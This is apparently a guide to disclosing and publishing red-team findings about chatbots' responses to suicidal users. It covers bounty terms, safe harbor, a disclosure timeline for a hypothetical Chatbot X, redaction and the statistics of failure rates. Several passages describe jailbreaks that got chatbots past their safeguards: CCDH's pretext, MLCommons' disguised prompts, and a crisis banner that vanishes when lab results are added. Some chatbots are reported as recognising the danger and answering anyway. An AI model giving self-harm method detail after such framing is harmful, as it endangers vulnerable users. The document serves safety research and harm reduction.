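OpenAI rejects jailbreaks that only return information "easily findable via search engines", a rule it could apply to almost any response about suicide methods. An evaluator should therefore explain in the first paragraph of the report what the chatbot added, such as ranking the methods or fitting them to the user's circumstances, and suggest a specific fix. OpenAI's general disclosure page covers only security flaws and incidents.

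Anthropic lists its reporting channels in several places. Its security program excludes the content of model responses but provides an email address for safety issues and jailbreaks. Its list of voluntary commitments gives the company's user-safety address for the same purpose, and researchers can easily write to both. In June 2025, a public form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* accepted only jailbreaks related to biological threats. According to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, the company may stop processing notices from people who often send clearly unfounded ones, so one complete report is safer than 20 short ones.

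Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but its request that they stay silent until they receive written confirmation conflicts with any fixed deadline. A participant who agrees to this lets the company choose the publication date, the arrangement that Project Zero abandoned. Evaluators should settle the date before accepting a bounty's terms, or report outside the bounty and give up the payment.

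If a company's bug bounty excludes a problem, the company usually won't pay for a report of it, but researchers can still send one. CERT/CC advises companies to handle an out-of-scope report as usual if they can fix the problem.

### When the weakness is already known

Owiredu-Ashley (2026) did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI before publishing *ADVERSA*, which describes successful jailbreaks of their models on subjects other than self-harm. Owiredu-Ashley saw no need to, because the jailbreaks relied on widely known ways of framing a request and revealed no new technical vulnerability. The paper withholds the exact prompts but offers them to researchers on request.

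The argument has some force, because a developer learns nothing from an email announcing that jailbreaks exist, and CERT/CC knows of no rule that obliges finders to report to the company. But Owiredu-Ashley had prompts that had worked on particular models, and the companies could have used them to check whether later versions still failed. Since the paper doesn't print the prompts, a company would have to notice the paper and ask for them.

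The case for notifying the developer is stronger in self-harm testing. A developer may know that its safeguards sometimes fail without knowing that its crisis banner disappears when a user adds normal laboratory results, as happened in the ChatGPT Health test. Sending three emails to report that is little work. If a weakness is already public, the evaluator can still notify the developer but set a shorter deadline, because delaying publication wouldn't keep the weakness secret.

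### Legal protection for testers

Evaluators who test a product without permission may breach its terms of service and could lose their accounts or be sued. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish research done in good faith.

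In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive some restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if someone else makes a legal claim against them. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. If Chatbot X ran on another developer's model, a promise from the app's maker wouldn't bind that developer.

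Many companies have their own safe harbor clause. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that didn't. Evaluators should check whether the clause covers tests for harmful output or only security research. The same question applies to the US Department of Justice's 2022 announcement, reported by CyberScoop, that it would no longer bring charges over good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue or close an account.

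HackerOne doesn't count research done for extortion as good faith, and it advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. An evaluator should never mention payment and a publication date in the same message, because the company may read it as blackmail. Using an account with a false age, as CCDH did, is a borderline case. Asking permission could alert the company and spoil the test, but an evaluator can ask whether the terms allow invented personas without revealing which accounts are involved or when the test will run.

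Evaluators with inside access usually work under a contract, and its terms on publication come first.

### A timeline for Chatbot X

Suppose the team finishes its analysis in early January 2027 and chooses a 45-day deadline.

| Date | Day | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | Sends the report without method detail, states that it will publish on 25 February, and asks for an acknowledgement within a week |
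| 18 January | 7 | Announces that it has reported a safety problem in Chatbot X; if the developer hasn't replied, tries a second channel |
| 25 January | 14 | If there is still no reply, asks a coordinator for help and informs the regulator |
| 15 February | 35 | Repeats the test on the current version |
| 18 February | 38 | Sends the developer the finished paper and invites a written response |
| 25 February | 45 | Publishes |
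| 11 March | 59 | Publishes at the latest, if the developer has earned an extension |

The announcement on day 7 is modelled on a trial at Project Zero. Within about a week of reporting a problem, Project Zero would name the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but give no technical details (Willis, 2025). This puts on record when the company learned of the problem. The red team should skip this step if Chatbot X is a little-known app, since the notice could advertise it.

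If the developer never replies, the team publishes on 25 February as planned. CERT/CC considers a company that was previously in contact unresponsive once it has been silent for two weeks and the agreed date has passed. If the two sides never set a date, CERT/CC waits until six weeks after the company's last response. A coordinator may be able to reach the company when the team can't, but CERT/CC specialises in security flaws and turns down some valid reports for lack of time. Even a silent company should receive the paper a few days before publication, because CERT/CC has found that surprise tends to make disclosure go worse.

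If the developer replies that it won't act, the team has no reason to wait and can publish at once, along with the developer's explanation. Project Zero does the same and adds its own assessment of the company's response.

A partial fix is the most likely outcome. Suppose that on 15 February Chatbot X ranks methods in 11 of 200 conversations, down from 38, and names METHOD E in none of 1,000. The paper should give the old and new rates with their dates and versions, and its headline should reflect the new rates. If the developer asks for more time to fix the remaining 11, the team can grant two weeks in return for a specific release date. It shouldn't grant a second extension without a strong reason, because users remain exposed during the delay.

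If the developer threatens legal action, the team should stop corresponding informally, keep every record and consult a lawyer before replying. The lawyer will want to see the terms of service, any safe harbor clause and the dated report. When a company has a history of hostility, CERT/CC suggests using a coordinator as a neutral go-between, or reporting or publishing anonymously. A threat may justify a short delay while the lawyer reads the paper, but it doesn't justify releasing the transcripts in protest, which would endanger readers and weaken the team's claim to good faith.

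Evidence that users are being hurt overrides the timetable. An example is a real conversation, shared by a user or a family, in which Chatbot X failed in the way the team had found. CERT/CC considers an embargo over once attackers are using a flaw, and advises everyone involved to publish whatever guidance they have. If the team received such a conversation on 1 February, it could tell the developer the same day and publish a short warning by 8 February, matching Project Zero's seven days. In it, the team would warn that Chatbot X's crisis safeguards are unreliable, advise people not to depend on them, and give a helpline. The full paper could still follow on 25 February. If the conversation suggests that a particular person is in danger now, the team should immediately contact the emergency services or whoever shared the conversation, before doing anything about disclosure.

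## Writing and redacting the paper

The team has just over five weeks to finish the paper while the developer of Chatbot X works on a fix. The team has already decided which details to leave out, but each of them probably appears in several places. If an author deletes a method from a quoted response, it may still appear in a chart label, a scoring script or a file name.

### Title, abstract and first page

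Many more people see a paper's title and abstract than read the rest. In *Responsible Reporting of Suicide During COVID-19*, Knipe, Hawton and colleagues (2021) point out that news stories about research often start from titles, abstracts and press releases. They wrote on behalf of ICSPRC, a collaboration of suicide researchers and charity leaders from 39 countries that formed during the pandemic.

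Three months earlier, ICSPRC (2020) wrote to journal editors asking them to keep suicide methods out of titles, avoid describing them in detail in the body of an article, and not describe novel methods at all. It had reason to address researchers, because Samaritans had observed that stories linking suicide to the pandemic came mostly from bereaved families and from experts and organisations that released data in alarmist language.

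Knipe and her co-authors softened two of these requests by adding "where possible", presumably because some research is about a particular method. A red-teaming paper is about a chatbot, so the letter's stricter wording suits it better.

ICSPRC's advice binds authors only if their journal adopts it. Authors should read their journal's instructions and follow the letter on anything those don't cover. The letter describes preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, as a particular problem because the public sees the findings before other scientists have checked them. A team that posts a preprint or a web report also has no editor to catch details that should have been redacted, so it should ask a colleague from outside the project to check the draft for them.

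The title should describe the study, as in "Chatbot X's responses to simulated users with suicidal thoughts", rather than quote a striking line from a transcript, as teams are often tempted to do. A descriptive title is duller, but it gives researchers what they need without revealing harmful details. The abstract should give the counts, the product version, the test dates and the main limitation instead of the most alarming example, which teams tend to include as an illustration. The team should also check the keywords, because authors often add the name of a self-harm method to help other researchers find the paper.

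ICSPRC also asks authors to avoid words such as "surge" and "epidemic", which led to sensational headlines during the pandemic. The first page should list a helpline.

### Content warnings

Samaritans advises that a warning at the start of a piece about suicide can help by letting vulnerable readers decide whether the content is suitable for them. Experiments give this advice little support. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled the studies that had tested such warnings. It included 12 eligible reports, according to a summary of the same title by Life in Mind, an Australian suicide-prevention service.

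People who saw a warning were just as upset by the material as people who didn't, and they felt worse while waiting for it. Warnings either made no difference to whether people looked at the material or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to look. Life in Mind reports that the researchers recommend against using warnings as a mental health tool.

Samaritans' argument is about choice rather than distress, so these results don't refute it directly. But the choice is worth less if hardly anyone uses it to turn away. Earlier studies also concentrated on people with traumatic experiences and post-traumatic stress disorder, which leaves a gap where evaluators most need evidence. In *Caution*, Bridgland told the Association for Psychological Science that people with depression or eating disorders might react similarly, but she had not yet studied them.

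A short content notice is still reasonable, as long as nobody relies on it to make a dangerous passage safe. Northeastern University's news article about its researchers' 2026 chatbot tests opens with a warning but still repeats some of the advice that chatbots had given about eating disorders. A notice that a paper contains explicit descriptions may even attract readers who are looking for a method. The Chatbot X team could write: "This paper discusses suicide and self-harm. It contains no information about methods." That gives readers the choice Samaritans wants and makes clear to anyone looking for a method that the paper doesn't contain one.

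### Figures and image descriptions

Screenshots are the riskiest figures because they reproduce a response word for word and people share them without the surrounding text. A bar chart of failures by method is a less obvious risk, because it lists the methods and ranks them by how readily the chatbot discusses them. The team can plot failures by risk level or question number instead.

Blurring works better for photographs than for text. Software can sometimes reconstruct blurred or pixelated words, particularly if the font is known. Cropping isn't safe either, since a word processor may keep the cropped part of the picture in the file. An author who needs to show the chatbot's interface should take a new screenshot of a harmless conversation.

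Most journals and websites also attach a text description to each image for people who can't see it. Some programs write this description automatically, and a careful author may copy out the words in the image, so the description needs the same redaction as the image. "Bar chart: Chatbot X failed in 38 of 200 conversations at the high risk level" gives blind readers the same information as the chart.

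### Quoted examples

*Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (2024) shows a good way to present examples. It sorts chatbot replies into safe and unsafe ones, prints a safe reply in full, and replaces an unsafe one with a bracketed note saying that the author removed the reply and what kind of information it gave. Readers learn which model failed, on which numbered prompt, and in what way.

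However, the safe reply in that example restates the user's request before declining to help. Chatbots often do this, so a printed refusal can reveal a prompt that the authors meant to withhold.

A redaction label should tell readers what kind of material is missing and roughly how much. "[Removed: 60 words comparing methods]" shows that the response was substantial, while "[Redacted]" could hide a sentence or a page. For a single word, a fixed-length label is safer than a black bar because the bar's width reveals the word's length.

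Paraphrase needs as much care as quotation because rewriting a chatbot's advice in academic prose keeps the information. A safe paraphrase describes only what the response did, for example that it "compared methods" or "encouraged secrecy".

### Two reports by the same group

CCDH has tried both printing and redacting. *Fake friend* (August 2025) described conversations between ChatGPT and three invented 13-year-olds, and classed just over half of 1,200 responses as harmful. It printed in full a farewell note written by ChatGPT and listed the researchers' prompts.

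CCDH had good reasons to publish the chatbot's farewell note and the prompts. If it had only said that the chatbot wrote a note, a company could have replied that the note was a stiff template no child would use. Readers who see the note can judge that. The note contains no instructions, so it isn't dangerous in the way a response about methods would be. Publishing the prompts also let other people repeat the test. Newser's *Watchdog Slams 'Ineffective' ChatGPT Guardrails for Teens* reported that CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called ChatGPT's safeguards "completely ineffective", and the public could fairly ask to see the evidence for such a strong accusation.

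But the note is also a template written in the voice of a child, and young people are more susceptible to contagion than adults. Printing it went against the spirit of the guidelines' rule on suicide notes. It was also unnecessary, since others conveyed the finding without it. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, and its story, which PBS published as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), called the letter "heartbreaking". This outside reaction answers the objection about stiff templates. In *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*, the Jed Foundation, a youth suicide-prevention charity, described only the kinds of responses and still called for urgent action. Even CCDH's web summary, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), covers the notes in half a sentence.

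Listing the prompts carried a different risk. *Fake Friend* explained how the researchers had got past ChatGPT's refusals, and when CCDH tested a newer model on 16 September, nearly six weeks later, the same pretext still worked in some cases. OpenAI had time to fix the problem, but readers of the report could try the pretext themselves in the meantime.

That September test led to CCDH's later report, which covers OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content. In it, CCDH showed four examples, keeping ChatGPT's introduction and follow-up to its answer but replacing the harmful part with "[Redacted]".

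The remaining sentences are surprisingly strong evidence that ChatGPT recognised the danger and continued anyway, which the farewell note alone would not show. The model acknowledged that the subject was sensitive, assured the user that it was answering safely, gave the answer, and offered to do more.

The redaction did remove useful information. CCDH counted a response as harmful if it could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder, or if it presented such behaviour as positive or normal. Readers can't tell from the bare label which of these applied, how long the missing passage was, or whether they would have agreed with the rating. This mattered less than it would have in *Fake Friend*, because the redacted report's main claim was that OpenAI had answered only one of 20 complaints, which readers can assess without seeing a farewell note. A label such as "[Removed: a complete farewell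 note]" would have restored much of the missing information.

CCDH also removed too little in places. It left the prompts visible and quoted a phrase that had gotten the chatbot to comply. The sentences around the redacted note list its themes, in effect outlining it. In an example about eating disorders, a quantity that should have been redacted appears in both the prompt and the chatbot's introduction. Authors who keep the text around a redaction have to redact the harmful details there too.

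### One passage, redacted three ways

Suppose the Chatbot X team wants to illustrate its fourth finding, that the chatbot adapted method information to a user's circumstances. The capitalised terms are again placeholders.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Private notes | After 23 messages, a user aged AGE who worked as JOB and lived near PLACE B said they wanted to die. Chatbot X recommended METHOD A because PLACE B was close, and gave INSTRUCTIONS. It added a helpline number in its last sentence. |
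| Too much removed | After 23 messages, a user [redacted]. Chatbot X [redacted]. |
| Too little removed | After 23 messages, a user aged AGE who worked as JOB and lived near PLACE B said they wanted to die. Chatbot X recommended [redacted] because PLACE B was close, and gave [redacted]. It added a helpline number in its last sentence. |
| Adequate | After 23 messages, an adult who had mentioned where they lived said they wanted to die. Chatbot X recommended a method and adapted it to the user's circumstances. [Removed: 46 words of method detail.] It added a helpline number in its last sentence. |

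The heavily redacted version is safe but useless, because a reader can't tell whether Chatbot X refused. It even hides the helpline number, which is harmless and which the developer would want readers to know about.

The two visible gaps make the lightly redacted version look more careful than it is. PLACE B probably gives away METHOD A, and the word "because" confirms the connection. The age and job make the person easier to identify and add nothing to the finding.

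In the adequate version, the reader still learns that the user had disclosed an intention to die, that the response was specific to that user, and that help came last. The team can test the passage by showing it to a colleague who hasn't read the transcripts and asking them to guess the method. If the colleague guesses correctly, the team needs to cut more.

### What HarmCheck covers

Hate speech researchers had to decide how to print dangerous text before chatbot evaluators did. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) proposed a checklist called HarmCheck for papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Authors write a short statement under each of the checklist's five items.

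| Item | What authors state | What a self-harm paper also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm protocol | Who could be hurt, and how the team protected its researchers and raters | Whether a reader could act on any passage |
| Preview | Where the content warnings are | A helpline |
| Distance | How the layout separates harmful examples from the authors' own words | Deletion of method detail |
| Disclaim (optional) | Where the harmful text came from, and corrections of false claims | No source and no correction for claims about methods |
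| Respect | How the authors avoided demeaning terms and protected people's privacy | Particular care with real users' messages |

**Risk of harm protocol.** Kirk and colleagues identify three groups at risk from harmful text, who are the people it describes, those who work with it and those who read the research. They recommend regular check-ins, access to psychological support and less exposure to the text. For example, programmers can build their software with dummy text and load the real data only when they need it. The Chatbot X team could write its scoring script this way, so that only the raters read the farewell notes.

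In one example, researchers worked alone so that nobody else would accidentally see disturbing images on their screens. Privacy makes sense for suicide transcripts too, but raters should be able to reach a colleague.

**Preview.** The warning should be easy to see and come at least a page before the first harmful example. Kirk and colleagues knew of research suggesting that warnings could do harm, but judged that the benefits probably outweighed the risk. Later results from Bridgland and her co-authors make that judgement look less secure, although Kirk and colleagues also wanted to tell readers what to expect.

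Authors can print harmful examples in grey, watermark them, or replace words with placeholders so that a casual reader doesn't mistake a hateful sentence for the authors' opinion.

**Disclaim.** A paper that quotes a false claim should put the true one beside it and, where privacy allows, cite the source of the false claim. Kirk and colleagues meant this advice for misinformation, such as false stories about vaccines.

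To show respect, authors should remove names and other identifying details and keep slurs to a minimum. In a paper on hateful emoji, Kirk and her co-authors replaced the first vowel of each slur with an asterisk.

HarmCheck is a useful record of how a team worked, and its first item deserves more attention than evaluators usually give it. But it concentrates on discrimination, abuse and false information, which may distress or mislead readers. That focus gave little reason to consider a reader who wants to use the text. Grey print, watermarks and an asterisk in the name of a method do nothing to stop such a reader.

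The advice on correcting false claims is the most dangerous to carry over. If Chatbot X gave a wrong amount, a paper that printed the right one would be more harmful than the chatbot. Citing the source web page would lead readers to the information. Corrections are still appropriate for myths about suicide, such as the belief that asking someone about suicidal thoughts will plant the idea.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that no list of harms can be complete, and suggest that some illegal material, such as terrorist content, is severe enough to need extra safeguards. Details of self-harm methods should get extra safeguards for the same reason. They advise that the safest choice is to include no harmful examples, but their checklist, HarmCheck, doesn't ask authors which claim each example supports. A self-harm team should add that question, and another about whether the paper's files contain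 hidden copies of the examples. Kirk and colleagues illustrate HarmCheck with three earlier papers, two of which they had helped to write, and don't report testing whether it reduces harm.

### Results and discussion

Authors who have redacted every quotation can still reveal the method when they explain the results. A bar chart or table that breaks down failures by method can reveal it, and so can a sentence about an outlier, such as "the only failure in this group concerned METHOD E".

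A ranking of chatbots by overall failure rate is worth publishing because it puts pressure on companies, as naming a single chatbot does. A ranking by how much the chatbots disclose about a particular method has no comparable benefit.

The discussion section is risky because authors want to convince readers that a response was dangerous. They may write that it was medically accurate apart from one error, which endorses the rest and invites readers to look for the error. Authors can safely show that the response was dangerous by reporting the clinicians' ratings instead.

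Reference lists can also contain method names, because many studies have them in their titles. Authors can look for another source that supports the same point. If they can't find one, they can leave the title in the reference list without repeating it in the text.

### Appendix and supplementary files

In other fields, authors often paraphrase in the main text and put the originals in an appendix. For example, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) paraphrases the titles of advertisements in which AI agents offered people paid tasks. It keeps exact excerpts for a clearly marked appendix, with passwords, contact details and digital wallet addresses removed. This works because the dangerous parts are short strings that readers don't need.

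Kirk and colleagues praise a paper that blurred offensive images and put them in an appendix behind a blank page. This helps readers avoid the images but doesn't stop anyone who wants to see them. A marked appendix gives much less protection in a paper about suicide, because some readers may be looking for the harmful material. Search engines index the whole document, and an AI system can summarise the appendix as easily as the main text.

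The appendix is a good place for prompts without method detail, counts for each question and the scoring rules. The scoring rules need a separate check for method detail, because raters usually work from examples, which may name methods. A rule such as "Score as a failure if the response mentions METHOD A or METHOD C" can become "Score as a failure if the response names any method".

Code can contain the project's most complete list of self-harm methods, because a script that searches responses for harmful content may include every term the team could think of. The team should move these terms to a private file and publish the script without it, with a note on what the file contains and how many terms it has. They should also replace file names such as "METHOD_A_responses.csv" with numbers.

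### Text that remains in the file

Deleting a sentence is better than drawing a black box over it in a PDF, which usually leaves the text underneath, where anyone can select and copy it. Search engines can also find the hidden text, and screen readers may read it aloud. Turning each page into a picture removes the hidden text but makes the whole paper unusable with screen readers and so for the blind people who rely on them.

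Before publishing, the team should:

1. Delete the sensitive words in the original document, type the labels in their place, and export a new PDF.
2. Select all the text in the PDF, paste it into a plain text editor, and search it for every term on a private list of removed details, including abbreviations and misspellings.
3. Check the comments, tracked changes, document properties, bookmarks and image descriptions.
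4. Check spreadsheets for hidden rows, columns and sheets, and code notebooks for saved results.
5. Put the public code in a new repository, because deleting a file from an old one leaves it in the history.
6. Remove notes from the source files if the preprint server publishes them. Readers can download these files and see comments that never appear in the PDF.

The private list is a collection of method details, so it belongs with the transcripts and not in the project's shared folder. The check has to come before publication because many preprint servers keep earlier versions available after authors post a corrected one.

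### The statement about what is missing

Readers also need to know what the authors left out and why, so that they can judge each decision. *The representation of adolescent social media use*, a review of British newspaper articles that often dealt with teenage suicide, explains this well in a paragraph headed "Reporting decisions". It leaves out identifiable quotations because the aim was to show broad patterns instead of singling out articles, and because repeating stigmatising language might lend it legitimacy. It also omits the names of the young people in the stories.

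The best-known redacted paper on chatbots and self-harm is a 2025 preprint by Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University, who tested six AI models. They reported the models' failures to the companies, which then changed their models so that the same prompts no longer worked, according to The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025). The public version left out the strongest prompts, but other researchers could request the transcripts if an ethics board had approved their work. TIME reported that Schoene and Canca hoped to release a full version "once the test cases have been fixed".

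Telling the companies first was right, and it seems to have helped. A company can block a particular prompt without fixing the underlying weakness, but when the same researchers tested newer models in 2026, most of the models withstood repeated attempts to get harmful answers about suicide and self-harm. Lawsuits and public criticism that year may have contributed as much as the paper did.

Withholding the strongest prompts was also sensible. But authors who state what they removed can still leave in more detail than the statement suggests. The risk is greatest when a paper has few numbers, because without counts, authors have to persuade readers with examples. Schoene and Canca acknowledged that they had set no numerical threshold for when a model failed. For the 2026 tests, they calculated a failure rate for each model, which makes it easier to leave the examples out.

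Ethics approval is a reasonable condition for seeing transcripts, since applicants must explain their purpose to someone else to get it. But this condition also excludes capable people who have no ethics board to apply to. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, for example, had no ethics review because it was written outside any institution.

The promise of a fuller version is harder to defend. The authors would have to decide which models count and what failure rate counts as fixed, possibly without hearing from the companies. In 2026 they repeatedly tried to contact the companies whose models they had tested, and Northeastern University reported that they received no response. More importantly, as with METHOD E, a fix doesn't make method detail any safer to publish.

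The Chatbot X team should therefore promise to publish the remaining prompts that contain no method detail once they fail on the current version of Chatbot X and on other leading chatbots. It should separately state that it will never publish the method details.

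## Letting others check the result when details are withheld

The Chatbot X team will never publish its method details, so readers can't see the worst responses. Sceptical readers still need a way to check whether the chatbot wrote those responses, whether the raters judged them fairly, how often the failure occurs, and whether it still occurs. Most of the evidence on fairness and frequency is safe to publish. Someone outside the team has to see the responses to confirm that they exist.

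### A benchmark that withholds its prompts

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has published an unusually detailed account of what it withholds and why. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models with 264 plain requests for harmful material, 24 for each of 11 hazards, including suicide and self-harm. They then sent each model versions of them disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The disguises raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, but only from 14.06% to 16.05% for suicide and self-harm.

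| | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade; each hazard's rates, averaged over the eight models | Each model's rates for each hazard |
| Prompts | How the team chose them; broad categories of jailbreak | Disguised prompts, specific techniques and code |
| Rating | Scoring rules, stages of the automated rating, error rates | The AI models that did the rating, and their instructions |
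| Responses | None | All responses, human ratings and scoring records |

Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result, and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the material has a lawful use, whether lack of information is what holds attackers back, and how skilled the likely attackers are. Most of these criteria weigh against publishing details of suicide methods, because death is irreversible and a person at risk may need no skill and lack only the information.

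Another reason to withhold prompts, even harmless ones, is that developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. A team publishing self-harm results should say which reason applies to each item it withholds, because readers may accept one reason and reject the other.

Access is the weakest part of the scheme. The paper promises evidence to "authorized auditors and researchers", but doesn't explain how someone becomes authorised or how long a decision takes. It reports only one such review, in which an MLCommons member organisation examined the jailbreak techniques. The team also consulted child-safety experts, who advised that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations working against it. The paper mentions no similar consultation with suicide-prevention experts, who might have given the same advice about results in their field.

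### Whether the ratings are fair

Publishing a rubric, the written rules for scoring responses, lets readers object to a rule without seeing any responses. MLCommons gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for making it easier to carry out. For suicide and self-harm, a response with a 2 on either score counts as unsafe, so one that discourages suicide but includes usable instructions rightly fails. Widely available information scores only 1 for making the act easier, so a reader could reasonably ask how the raters would score a chatbot that ranked well-known methods.

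A good rubric doesn't show that the raters applied it well. Teams usually answer that doubt by reporting how often their raters agreed, but the raw percentage can mislead. Suppose 90% of responses are safe and two raters assign labels at random in that proportion. They will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

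In this example, raters would disagree on 18% of responses by chance alone. If they disagreed on 9%, their raw agreement would be 91%, but their alpha would be only 0.5.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used alpha to measure how consistently raters scored conversations with VERA-MH, Spring Health's test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Their alpha was 0.77, and an AI judge's alpha against the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. This is good evidence that trained people can apply the rubric consistently. But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health and trained on the rubric for the study, so the result doesn't show that outside clinicians would agree with them about which responses are safe.

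Agreement between two AI judges is even weaker evidence, because both can make the same mistakes. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.9 between two AI judges' risk scores for 810 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. But the correlation would be perfect even if one judge always scored two points higher than the other. The paper's first author, a psychiatrist, also checked the automated scores, so that check was not independent.

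More usefully, MLCommons published its AI judge's error rates. Compared with human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of responses even if all of them were safe, and it flagged only 18.65% of the responses to disguised prompts. The 859 responses that people labelled were probably harder to judge than the rest. Readers can spot this problem only because Maple and colleagues published the error rates, and it means nobody knows how accurate the 16.05% figure for suicide and self-harm is. The human labels are uncertain too. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was unsafe (0.88), but only one person labelled each of the other 819.

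The Chatbot X team can avoid this by measuring its judge's errors on a random sample of Chatbot X's own responses, including some the judge passed.

### How often the failure occurs

CCDH's *Fake Friend* report classed 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as harmful, or 53%. If the responses were independent, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error would apply:

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 1,200) = 2.8 percentage points

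The range would be about 50% to 56%. But the responses came from only 60 prompts, each sent 20 times. If ChatGPT nearly always answers a particular prompt harmfully, sending it 20 times adds little information beyond the first answer.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-prompt correlation, which is 0 when two responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 when each prompt always gets the same result. They calculate the effective sample size by dividing the number of responses by 1 + (repetitions − 1) × correlation. With 20 repetitions per prompt and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,200 responses are then equivalent to about 114 independent ones, and the range widens to about 44% to 62%.

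The true correlation could be higher than 0.5. Stamatis and colleagues published a separate rate for each of the 30 questions they put to GPT-5, and those rates imply a correlation of about 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 would give *Fake Friend* a range of 42% to 64%. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is only a guide, but it suggests that 0.5 is not an extreme assumption. Even with a correlation of 1, the range would be 41% to 66%.

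The wider ranges apply if the 60 prompts are meant to represent everything a distressed teenager might ask. The 53% figure is much more precise as a description of those 60 prompts alone. The results therefore support the claim "More than half of these responses were harmful" but not "ChatGPT gives harmful answers more than half the time."

Evaluators should publish the count for every prompt, so that readers can calculate the correlation instead of assuming it. For *Fake Friend*, this would be a list of 60 numbers, without any of the prompts' wording. An evaluator planning a new test can get a more precise answer for the same money by using more prompts and repeating each one fewer times. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,200 responses from 240 prompts sent five times each would be worth 400 independent ones, and the margin of error would shrink from 9 points to 5.

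Readers can't tell from counts alone whether the prompts were fair, because an evaluator could have discarded every prompt that the chatbot handled well. Maple and colleagues explain that they kept only seed prompts on which at least two of 12 models had failed, and favoured those that most models had handled safely. This lets readers see why the reported rates don't describe ordinary use.

Small samples also explain why MLCommons withheld each model's results by hazard. Each of the eight models answered 24 plain prompts on suicide and self-harm, so the 14.06% rate corresponds to 27 unsafe responses out of 192. A single model with 3 failures in 24 would have a rate of 12.5%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 31%. An MLCommons member suggested publishing such sensitive results only with a margin of error, and Maple and colleagues agreed. They could have calculated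 a margin for the small sample but not for the judge's mistakes, so they didn't publish individual models' results by hazard. The rule is sensible, but it prevents the public from learning which of the eight models is worst on suicide. An evaluator who intends to name a product should plan for enough prompts from the start.

A result of zero failures needs the same care. Stamatis and colleagues gave clinicians 600 random conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash provided crisis resources in all six. They conclude that fewer than 0.5% of conversations are likely to contain a missed case, using the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of conversations checked. That figure is correct, but most of the 600 conversations didn't involve a user at risk. For users who are at risk, the relevant sample is only six conversations, and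 success in all six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The audit also included a larger and more reassuring set of 80 conversations in which a separate safety system had missed the risk, and Ash provided resources in 77 of them. The company can't publish the conversations without exposing its users, but readers can use the counts to work out how strong the evidence is.

### Whether the failure still occurs

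The best argument for publishing prompts is that others can then repeat the test. In a January 2026 study, Stamatis and colleagues repeated four published test sets on newer models, and thanked the original authors for making the prompts available. The four sets were McBain's 30 questions, a set from CCDH, SimpleSafetyTests, and the jailbreak test from Northeastern University. The Northeastern researchers had withheld their strongest prompts but published enough for others to run one scenario about self-harm and one about suicide.

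The replication's results varied by test. On CCDH's self-harm prompts, 12% of GPT-5's responses were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. On SimpleSafetyTests and the jailbreak scenarios, all the models were close to perfect. Readers of only the original papers would not have known that one problem had become worse in a newer model while others had almost disappeared.

A near-perfect score on a public test is hard to interpret, because the developers may have fixed the weakness or the models may have learned the published prompts. Stamatis and colleagues also tested the models through programming interfaces, without the other safeguards in the ChatGPT app, so their results may differ from what ordinary users see.

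A private test set prevents developers from training on the prompts. MLCommons divides the prompts for its general safety benchmark into a public practice set and a private official one. Outsiders have to trust that the private prompts are reasonable. The prompts stop being private if a company keeps what testers send to its servers, which is one reason Maple and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights. But they took their seed prompts from the public practice set, so developers could have trained on the original versions.

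The Chatbot X team can combine the two approaches by giving the developer half of its prompts and keeping the other half for the retest. Suppose 1 of the 11 failures remaining on 15 February came from the 100 conversations that used prompts the developer had seen, and the other 10 came from the 100 that used prompts it had not. Before the fix, each half produced about 19 failures per 100 conversations. The fix roughly halved the failure rate on unseen prompts, but the results on familiar prompts alone would suggest that it had almost solved the problem.

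### An open test and a closed one

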